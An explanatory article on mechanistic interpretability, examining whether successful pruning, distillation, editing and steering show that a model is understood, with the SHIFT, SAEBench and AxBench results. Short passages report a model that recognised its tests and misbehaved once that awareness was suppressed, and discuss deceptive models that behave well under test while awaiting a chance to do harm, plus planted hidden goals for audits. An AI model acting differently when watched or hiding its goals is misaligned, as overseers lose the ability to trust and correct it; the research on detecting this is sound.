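# Using pruning and distillation outcomes as evidence that a model is understood

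## Pruning, distillation, editing and what it means to understand a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers design the training procedure that sets the weights but don't design the weights themselves, so a finished model comes with no description of how it works. Researchers try to produce one by examining the model's parts, and they sometimes support a proposed description by using it to change the model. They delete the parts thought to be idle, or rewrite the part thought to hold a fact, and if the model then behaves as intended, they count this as evidence for the description. Whether this is justified is disputed, because methods that use no such description often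 succeed at the same tasks.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. After the prompt "Paris is located in", a competent model gives "France" a high logit.

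Between input and output, the model keeps one vector for each token, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector begins as a fixed code for the token, its embedding. A stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units or neurons. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own; in the field's jargon, heads and MLPs "read" from it and "write" to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ as

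$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h'_k$ is the stream once the heads of layer $k$ have added their output. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalization.)

Attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. At the final token of the Paris prompt, "in", a head computes a weight for each token so far, mixes their vectors in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds it to the stream at "in". If most of the weight falls on "Paris", information about the city arrives at the place where the model must produce its answer. An MLP works on each token's stream separately:

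$$\Delta h = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function whose output is one number per neuron, the neuron's activation. Each neuron has its own column in $W_2$, a fixed direction that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Heads and neurons thus make separate, additive contributions, which is why *Weight Patching* (2026) uses them as its basic units of intervention.

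Neurons and heads are convenient units, though perhaps not the natural ones. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a single head can too. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept and may involve many neurons. These patterns are often directions in the residual stream.

### Five ways to change or copy a model

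Pruning removes weights, neurons, attention heads or layers from a trained model. For example, an engineer might delete a third of a model's heads so that it fits on a phone. Sparsity is the fraction removed. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. At 50% sparsity, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix keeps its shape, but about 8.4 million of its 16.8 million entries become zero. Because the zeros are scattered, ordinary hardware may run the model no faster. Structured pruning removes whole units, such as heads or neurons, so the matrices can shrink. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its own software, setting a head to zero leaves the parameter count and the computation unchanged until a further step physically removes the masked channels.

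Engineers usually choose which parts of a model to prune by ranking them with an attribution score, which estimates how much each part contributes to an output or to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). They often retrain the pruned model to recover lost performance. Retraining makes the evidence harder to interpret, because the remaining weights can change to perform functions that the deleted ones used to perform.

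Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher; a company might train a small, cheap model to imitate its large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, start from the observation that a teacher's low probabilities carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, yet that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. To bring such ratios out, they divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. With $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $z_i$ for the student's,

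$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}, \qquad q_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose that after "Paris is located in" the teacher gives a logit of 10 to "France", 6 to "Europe" and 2 to "Italy", and ignore every other token. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. At $T=4$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student has much more to learn from. Its loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

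$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda\,T^2\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)} \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,\log q_y^{(1)}$$

The sum over $i$ is the cross-entropy between the softened distributions, which is smallest when the student's matches the teacher's. The other term is the ordinary loss on the correct answer $y$, at a temperature of 1, and Hinton and colleagues recommend giving it a much lower weight. The gradients from the softened targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms steady when the temperature changes. At very high temperatures, with both sets of logits centred on zero, minimizing the softened term amounts to minimizing the squared differences $(z_i - v_i)^2$, so the student learns to copy the teacher's logits. According to *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), the student and teacher conventionally use the same temperature but don't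 have to.

Both terms of the distillation loss concern outputs. This fits Hinton and colleagues' view of a model's knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors" rather than a particular set of weights. A student can score perfectly on this loss while computing its answers quite differently from the teacher.

Knowledge editing changes a specific fact in a trained model and aims to leave everything else alone, as when an editor alters one weight matrix so that the model completes "Paris is located in" with "Italy". A good edit also holds when someone rephrases the prompt, and it leaves Lyon in France. ROME, a classic editing method, adds to an MLP's output matrix a correction of rank one, $\Delta W = uv^\top$. For an input $x$ to that matrix the new output is

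$$(W_2 + uv^\top)x = W_2x + u\,(v^\top x)$$

so the edit pushes the output in the direction $u$, and only to the extent that $x$ points along $v$. If $v$ picks out "Paris" and little else, the side effects should be small.

Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. For example, a developer might try to remove what a model knows about nerve agents without harming its knowledge of school chemistry. Unlearning installs no new answer, and its success is harder to recognise because a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain the knowledge behind it.

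Continual updating repeatedly adds new facts or skills to a model over its working life while preserving the old ones. For example, a monthly update might teach a model the name of the new mayor of Paris without making its French worse.

### Finding where a behaviour happens

Localization means identifying the components or weights responsible for a behaviour or a piece of knowledge. For the Paris prompt, it means finding the heads and neurons that make the model favour "France".

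Ablation is the crudest tool. The researcher switches one component off, runs "Paris is located in" again and checks whether the model still ranks "France" first. This can mean setting the component's activity to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) considers the average slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) prefers the value from another input, citing an argument that both zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually have. If so, a wrong answer after ablation might come from the network's unusual state rather than from the loss of what the component normally supplied.

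There is a further difficulty. The activations on the Paris prompt reflect many things at once: that the text is English, that the city is Paris, that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component can spoil the answer by disturbing any of them. Activation patching lets the researcher choose which one to vary. It needs two prompts and three runs of the model:

1. Run "Paris is located in" and save the activations. The answer is "France".
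2. Run "Rome is located in". The answer is "Italy".
3. Run the Rome prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component, at one token, with the saved value from the Paris run.

If the answer moves towards "France", that activation carried information about which city was in question. The researcher then repeats the third run for other components and tokens. A common measure is the difference $m$ between the logits of "France" and "Italy", rescaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch:

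$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Rome}}}{m_{\text{Paris}} - m_{\text{Rome}}}$$

If $m$ is 4 on the Paris prompt, $-4$ on the Rome prompt and 2 after the patch, the component recovers $6/8$, or 75%, of the difference. The ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is awkward to read as a share.

Patching shows only what differs between the two prompts. Components that represent "the answer is a country" behave the same way for Paris and Rome, so swapping their activations changes nothing, even if the model depends on them heavily. To find the components that track the prompt's language, one would patch from "Paris se trouve en" instead.

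The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from the Paris run into the Rome run, as above, tests whether it is sufficient to produce "France". Copying from the Rome run into the Paris run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "France". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric. If either of two heads can produce the country on its own, each is sufficient, but a necessity test that overwrites one head at a time would miss both because the other head still produces the answer. If the model needs both heads together, a necessity test finds each of them and a sufficiency test finds neither. Causal tracing, the form of patching behind ROME, uses no second prompt and corrupts the original with random noise.

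Repeated patching can reduce a model to a circuit, a subset of its components said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers then test the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour. The procedure looks much like pruning, and Conmy and colleagues adapt a score from the pruning literature to search for circuits. But a circuit only has to preserve one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts, while someone who prunes a model for use generally wants to keep most of its abilities.

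### Four senses of "understood"

Saying that researchers understand how a model completes "Paris is located in" might mean only that they can list where the computation happens, such as in particular MLP layers at the token "Paris" and particular attention heads at the token "in".

Understanding a model might mean knowing how its parts produce a behaviour. An invented example of such an account is that certain neurons respond to "Paris" by writing a direction that stands for France, and a later head copies this direction to the last token, where it raises the logit of "France". Barez and colleagues insist that such an account is different from a list of the places involved. A transformer can hold the same information redundantly in many components, and a component with a strong causal effect may still be a small part of the mechanism. Mechanistic understanding requires a correct account of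 both which parts produce the behaviour and how they do it.

Someone may also claim to understand a model because they can predict its behaviour on new inputs, such as what it will say after "Paris, Texas is located in". Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure of this: how accurately people predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs with an explanation, minus how accurately they do so without it. They subtract the second figure because people can predict quite well from experience alone. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likens a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, because the only grounds for believing it are external to its content, such as a good track record. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

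Finally, "understood" can mean that researchers can change the behaviour at will, so that the model outputs "Italy", or stops answering questions about Paris, while its other behaviour stays the same.

Definitions of understanding in the field do not separate knowing a model's mechanisms, predicting its behaviour and changing that behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to accomplish other practical goals, such as more precise control. On that definition, a successful edit can count as understanding if it succeeded because of knowledge of the mechanism, but the success alone does not show that it did. The field also does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", according to *There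 Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). The dispute is over whether the ability to change a behaviour is evidence that one knows where and how the model produces it, and that one could predict it on new inputs.

### The inference from success to understanding

Sharkey and colleagues list the achievement of engineering goals among the ways to test an explanation of a model's parts. Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

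1. A researcher forms an account of which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and how.
2. The account picks out what to change.
3. The researcher makes the change and it works: the target behaviour changes as intended and the rest stays intact.
4. Therefore the account is right.

For the Paris prompt, the account might be that the MLP in layer 17 supplies the country. The researcher edits that MLP. The model then answers "Italy" to every rephrasing of the prompt, and its answers about Lyon don't change, so the researcher concludes that layer 17 held the fact.

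As a deduction this fails, since a wrong account can also lead to a change that works. It can still be good evidence, and probability theory gives the amount. Write $A$ for "the account is right" and $S$ for "the change works". Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(\text{not }A\mid S)} = \frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(S\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

How strongly a successful change supports an account of a model depends mostly on how likely the change was to work even if the account were wrong. Suppose the change would work nine times in ten if the account were right. If it would work only one time in ten under a wrong account, success multiplies the odds that the account is right by nine. If it would work eight times in ten under a wrong account, success multiplies those odds by only 1.125.

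Comparisons can help estimate how much an account of the model's parts contributed to a successful intervention. In a matched control, the researcher keeps the budget, data and training the same and varies only the choice of components, often by picking them at random. If the account picks out layer 17 but editing layer 5 works as well, success at layer 17 is weak evidence for the account. Another comparison is between an interpretability-guided method, which uses the account to decide what to change, and a black-box method, which uses general statistics, gradients or outputs without an account of what any part does. A guided method may beat random choice comfortably and still do no better than a black-box ranking. The choice of parts then mattered, but the researcher could have made an equally good choice without the account.

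Success also supports only the parts of the account that the researcher used to choose the target. To edit layer 17, the researcher needed the claim that layer 17 supplies the country. Any further explanation of how its neurons do so played no part in that choice, and could be entirely false without changing the result of the edit.

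## The view that beating other methods on a practical task shows understanding

Researchers hoped to learn from pruning neural networks long before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), scored each unit of a small network by its relevance, defined as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. They estimated this from a derivative, removed the least relevant units and hoped to read the behaviour of the rest as a minimal set of rules. Babak Hassibi and David Stork, in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1992), also expected pruning to make rule extraction possible in some cases. They pruned a network for a text-pronunciation task to 1,560 weights, which is still a lot to turn into rules but far fewer than the 18,000 an earlier network had used.

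These researchers expected understanding to come after pruning, because a smaller network has fewer parts to explain. Some interpretability researchers now argue that if an account of a model's internals lets people solve a problem better than anyone else can, the account probably captures something real about the model. Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, has made this case in detail.

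### Illusory and unimportant insights

Marks worries that some of the field's insights are illusory, and the leading example is the saliency map, which marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. These maps often look persuasive. For a photograph of a bird, the bright pixels may trace its outline, eye and beak. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on anything the network has learned. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which leaves no real relationship between image and label to explain.

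Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same pictures however many layers the researchers randomized. With two others, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird stayed visible, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original map. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, draws similar pictures. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests, so the result counts against only some saliency methods. But a person looking at the pictures could not have told which methods to trust. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) later planted hidden triggers in image classifiers and tested whether 16 such tools could highlight them (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). The tools often struggled to beat an edge detector.

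The same thing can happen with newer tools. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the feature descriptions scored about as well as those for trained models.

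The random-network check is easy to run once someone has thought of it. But Marks argues that researchers tend to invent such checks after a new kind of claim has spread, so for a while nobody knows how to test it. A practical task needs no tailor-made check, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it.

Marks also worries about insights that are true but unimportant. Marks compares the situation to neuroscience, and considers its findings less likely to be illusory. Some neuroscientists have long hoped for a strong truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, the field has produced nothing that works better than alcohol. People in the field can't easily tell whether the next few discoveries will lead to one or whether it is still far off. Solving even a toy problem better than anyone else gives some indication of how close they are.

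### Three kinds of contest

Marks's remedy is to show that an interpretability method beats other methods on a downstream application, a task whose goal can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Making a model more honest is such a task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour is not, since only an interpretability method could do it. Someone who makes a model more honest by using its internals and a set of honesty-related examples should also try telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them. If any of these works as well, the interpretability method's success is weak evidence for the account of the internals.

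Marks distinguishes three kinds of contest by what the competitors may do:

- In a fair fight, every method gets the same data and the same access to the model. The task can be a toy.
- With no holds barred, competitors may also go and get whatever would help, such as new training data.
- In the wild, the problem is one that people actually face, and the researcher didn't set it up.

Marks asks only for fair fights, arguing that they provide most of the validation. Harder contests also depend on whether the problem is likely to come up in practice, which is a separate question. This seems right if the aim is to test an insight, but it makes the result depend heavily on the rules. A method can win a fair fight because the rules exclude the obvious solution, in which case the win doesn't show whether anyone should use the method.

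### The SHIFT experiment

Marks's own example comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The task was to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting gender alone. The researchers could not use labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors to build the classifier. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

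The classifier was a simple linear one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Sparse autoencoders decomposed the activations $x$ of each attention block, MLP and residual stream layer as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is (zero for most features), $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. The method, Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming or SHIFT, then has four steps:

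1. Estimate how much each feature matters to the classifier. With $m$ as the negative log probability of the correct label, the effect of a feature is $m$ with the feature set to zero, minus $m$ as normal. This gave a circuit of 67 features.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, looking at the general web text and other documents that activate it most and at the tokens whose probabilities change when it is ablated. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many simply detected gendered pronouns or names.
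3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, with the features still ablated.

One competing method is an adaptation of concept bottleneck probing. A person picks 20 keywords related to the intended task, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation". The method represents each biography by 20 numbers, each measuring the biography's similarity to the model's vector for one keyword. It then trains a classifier on those numbers alone, which should give the classifier little information about gender.

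| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

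Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives profession accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy of the four. SHIFT with retraining almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its labelled data included no male nurses or female professors.

The rows for 55 features and 55 neurons are the most useful for judging whether the researchers understood anything. In both, a program used the balanced data to pick the components with the most influence on gender accuracy. People who chose features by reading them, without that data, matched the program's choice of features on average and did better for the worst group. Neurons did much worse even when picked using the balanced data, and the researchers gave up on a version of SHIFT with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them.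 So the human readings of the features carried information about what to remove. The listed comparisons don't include ablating 55 of the 67 features at random, which would have been the simplest matched control. The success also doesn't support Marks and colleagues' map of how features influence one another, since SHIFT didn't use it.

### Deleting the gendered words

Deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training a classifier on what is left works about as well as SHIFT and is much simpler. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, argues that the task is therefore too simple to validate SHIFT, since features that only respond to particular words would have been enough.

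A reply to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* distinguishes between using such an experiment to learn whether the method works at all and using it to learn whether the method does better than the alternatives. The method might have failed, for instance because ablating the features left enough trace of gender for the retrained classifier to pick up again. That didn't happen, and the result still stands. But the word-deletion result removes the evidence that the method does better than the alternatives.

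SHIFT may have succeeded only because, on these biographies, removing the features amounts to removing the words. If so, it should fail wherever word deletion fails, which undermines the defense that SHIFT would keep working on tasks where word deletion would not. Marks accepts this objection. Saliency maps seem to have been an elaborate kind of edge detection, and Marks will worry that SHIFT is just elaborate word deletion until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and word deletion fails.

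Even so, someone using SHIFT can discover that gender is the problem by inspecting features, whereas someone who deletes gendered words must already know it. Marks and colleagues present this as one of the method's advantages, but the biography task doesn't test it, because everyone involved knew about gender from the start.

Marks holds that a method must beat the best competitor that exists, not just the best one its authors know of. This is a problem for the argument from practical success, because nobody can list every method that might work. When the SHIFT paper came out, the concept bottleneck was the only reasonable competitor its authors could think of. A win is therefore always provisional, and it is weakest as evidence just after publication, when few people have tried to match it.

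There is also some direct evidence on whether practical tasks expose illusions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for sparse autoencoders:

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders trained on Pythia-1B with others trained on a copy with random weights. Autoencoders for the trained model did clearly better at removing spurious correlations and only slightly better on automatic descriptions, as Marks would predict. But on another of its tests, which measures whether ablating one concept's features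 disturbs only that concept, the autoencoders for the random network scored higher. The designers built these scores to compare autoencoders for the same model, so neither result is conclusive. Still, an uninformative method can evidently score well on a test with a practical-looking goal.

### Success as proof and success for its own sake

Other researchers also want to see interpretability methods succeed on practical tasks, but not always for Marks's reason. Stephen Casper, who wrote *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, said in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI risk research, that interpretability work for AI safety leaned too far towards basic understanding. He wanted a compromise between that and engineering, partly because engineering applications help show whether the field is making progress. One could accept this claim about the field's progress without believing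 that any particular success proves a particular explanation.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* moves further from the idea of proof. The company's interpretability team describes giving up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They choose a long-term goal, or "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently under test, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it on a current model. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complicated ones only if those fail.

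Google DeepMind's main example concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's tests but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being evaluated, which they had derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind stress that the researchers had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside the model, and count this in the project's favour because the intervention was useful anyway. They classify it as work with model internals that isn't interpretability.

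The same case is much less impressive for Marks's purposes. Google DeepMind acknowledge in a note that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case it might have produced the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt this, but the higher rate of bad behaviour alone can't rule it out.

The two positions partly overlap. The Google DeepMind team also uses proxy tasks to avoid fooling itself, and it accepts a correct prediction about an intervention as a test of understanding. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of direction, Neel Nanda says that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, but that true insights aren't necessarily useful. So in addition to Marks's requirement, the team wants the task to stand in for something important. Critics reply that scores of this kind end up replacing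 understanding, as *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues.

Failures on practical tasks have been informative too. Google DeepMind predicted that classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, but they mostly didn't. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, partly because of such results and after months in which it had learned little from better reconstruction scores. This failure is limited as evidence because the classifiers relied on sparsity, whereas SHIFT relied on a person reading the features. *Pando* also treats failure as informative. It recommends its benchmark, which uses specially prepared models, mainly as a sanity check, on the grounds that a method that can't beat black-box methods there probably isn't ready for auditing real systems.

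*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes practical consequences as a general standard for the field. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings guide decisions that serve goals outside interpretability and that people would not otherwise have made. They grade such work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. They want methods that change a model's outputs to be compared with ordinary techniques such as prompting and fine-tuning, because comparing interpretability methods only with each other is "grading on a curve".

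Orgad and colleagues value practical results for their own sake and, like Marks, as evidence that a finding reflects the model rather than an artifact of the analysis. But they don't treat beating ordinary techniques as a substitute for other evidence. They list separate tests for whether an explanation identifies the components that cause a behaviour, whether changing those components leaves unrelated behaviour alone, and whether the finding holds for other models and settings. They also concede that many lines of research have yet to produce decisive evidence that interpretability methods outperform the alternatives.

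### Problems better left to standard methods

Marks doesn't expect interpretability to beat other methods on every task. Ordinary machine learning is very good at training models to behave in line with examples and feedback on their outputs. If a problem is easy to trigger and easy to recognise from a model's behaviour, training against it will usually work better than methods based on the model's internals. Marks puts flattery of users and resistance to jailbreaks in this category, along with most attempts to steer a model using demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

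Interpretability has better prospects where something blocks the ordinary approach, such as when the right data is hard to get. For example, all the X-rays showing pneumonia might come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another, so that a classifier learns to recognise the hospital. Collecting better data might mean moving sick patients. The biography task is a toy version of this problem. A more ambitious one is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code starts to misbehave in general. Google DeepMind describe a project that ablates unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, without altering the training data. Marks reports that it made models up to ten times less misaligned than normal training on the insecure code. This is a better test than the biographies because it is hard to see which words one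 could delete from the code to get the same effect, though other black-box methods might still match its results.

In other cases people can't judge the behaviour even after seeing it. A model might exploit a flaw in its instructions too subtly for reviewers to notice, or behave well on every available test while waiting for a real opportunity to do harm. An aligned model and a deceptive one would then give the same outputs, and people could distinguish them only by examining their internals. Marks thinks interpretability has the most to offer here, but contests on these problems are also the hardest to score, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can address this by training a model to have a known secret or hidden goal and asking others to find it. How much the result shows then depends on how closely the planted problem resembles one that arises by itself.

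## The view that success shows control and not understanding

Marks assumes that an illusory account of a model should fail when someone tries to use it. Sceptics doubt this. They accept that a successful edit shows control over the model's behaviour, but they think someone with a wrong account, or none, would often have succeeded too.

### How much one success is worth

The sceptical case turns on how often an edit would succeed even if the account behind it were wrong. Take an example with invented numbers. A researcher thinks it as likely as not that a certain head supplies the country after "Paris is located in". If that is right, an edit to the head has a 90% chance of working. As a matched control, the researcher makes the same kind of edit to heads picked at random, and it works 85% of the time. If that is also the chance of success under a wrong account, then a successful edit raises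 the researcher's confidence from 50% to only

$$\frac{0.90\times 0.5}{0.90\times 0.5+0.85\times 0.5}\approx 51\%$$

If the random edits work only 10% of the time, the same success raises the probability to 90%. If they work 85% of the time, the researcher would need 39 independent successes to reach 90%, and edits to similar prompts are rarely independent. A researcher who never runs the control can't tell which case applies.

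Comparing the head with random heads also tests only one of the many ways the account could be wrong. The head may merely pass on a country that an earlier layer worked out. Editing it would then work just as well, while editing random heads would mostly fail. The control's low success rate shows that not just any head would do, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test findings against explicit alternative hypotheses about the computation. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

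### Why wrong accounts often work

Networks are redundant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes them as overdetermined, meaning that several pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own. One symptom is the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher ablates one. Someone who deletes attention heads on a mistaken theory may therefore see no drop in performance. Redundancy makes success easier when the goal is to keep the model working, but harder when the goal is to remove something.

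A fixed budget also limits the damage a bad choice can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model can lose almost any 50 of its 1,000 heads without much harm. If the experiment removes 50, almost any ranking of the heads will look good, including a random one. Removing 400 might show which rankings are better.

Many edits also use the researcher's account of the model only to pick a layer, then use gradient descent to find whatever weight change produces the desired output. With millions of weights to adjust and only a few outputs to change, this can often succeed even in a badly chosen layer. That is one reason the work of Hase and colleagues and of Wang and Veitch on factual edits has been so important to the sceptics.

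Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a control of this kind. They held one part of each sparse autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. In some autoencoders that part was the features' directions, and in others it was the weights that decide when each feature is active. They used each autoencoder to edit facts. For example, copying the right feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

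A fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72, and one whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.73. Training could still change those directions substantially, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the direction itself. When the directions were fixed at their random values, the scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since it would leave all the other facts intact, so the random directions kept at most about half of the trained autoencoder's advantage over doing nothing. In every case, a training procedure chose which features to copy, so nobody had to know what any of them meant.

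Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7% to 9% of these features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Variance explained is a standard measure of success, and these autoencoders scored respectably on it even though their account of the activations was known to be mostly wrong. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than of sparse autoencoders themselves.

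### AxBench

People can also control a model very well without any account of its internals. The best-known evidence comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering that Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025. Steering means pushing a model's output towards a concept, such as getting it to mention baseball in whatever it writes. The team tested two versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

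Each method had to work a given concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions, such as "Write a poem". A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), following the instruction ($I$) and being fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

The overall score is zero if any of its three parts is zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "baseball" until the answer is unreadable. For the sparse autoencoders, the researchers chose the steering strength using some instructions and measured the result on others.

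The autoencoder method looks for a feature whose description matches the concept and amplifies it. Its competitors need no such description. For prompting, a second language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small added matrices, while LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn a change to its activations. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it, and adds the result to the stream. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, set AxBench's scores for the larger model beside new results of their own:

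| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, all features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, selected features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

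Prompting scored more than five times as high as the original autoencoder method. AxBench also tested how well methods detect a concept in text, and the autoencoders were not competitive there either.

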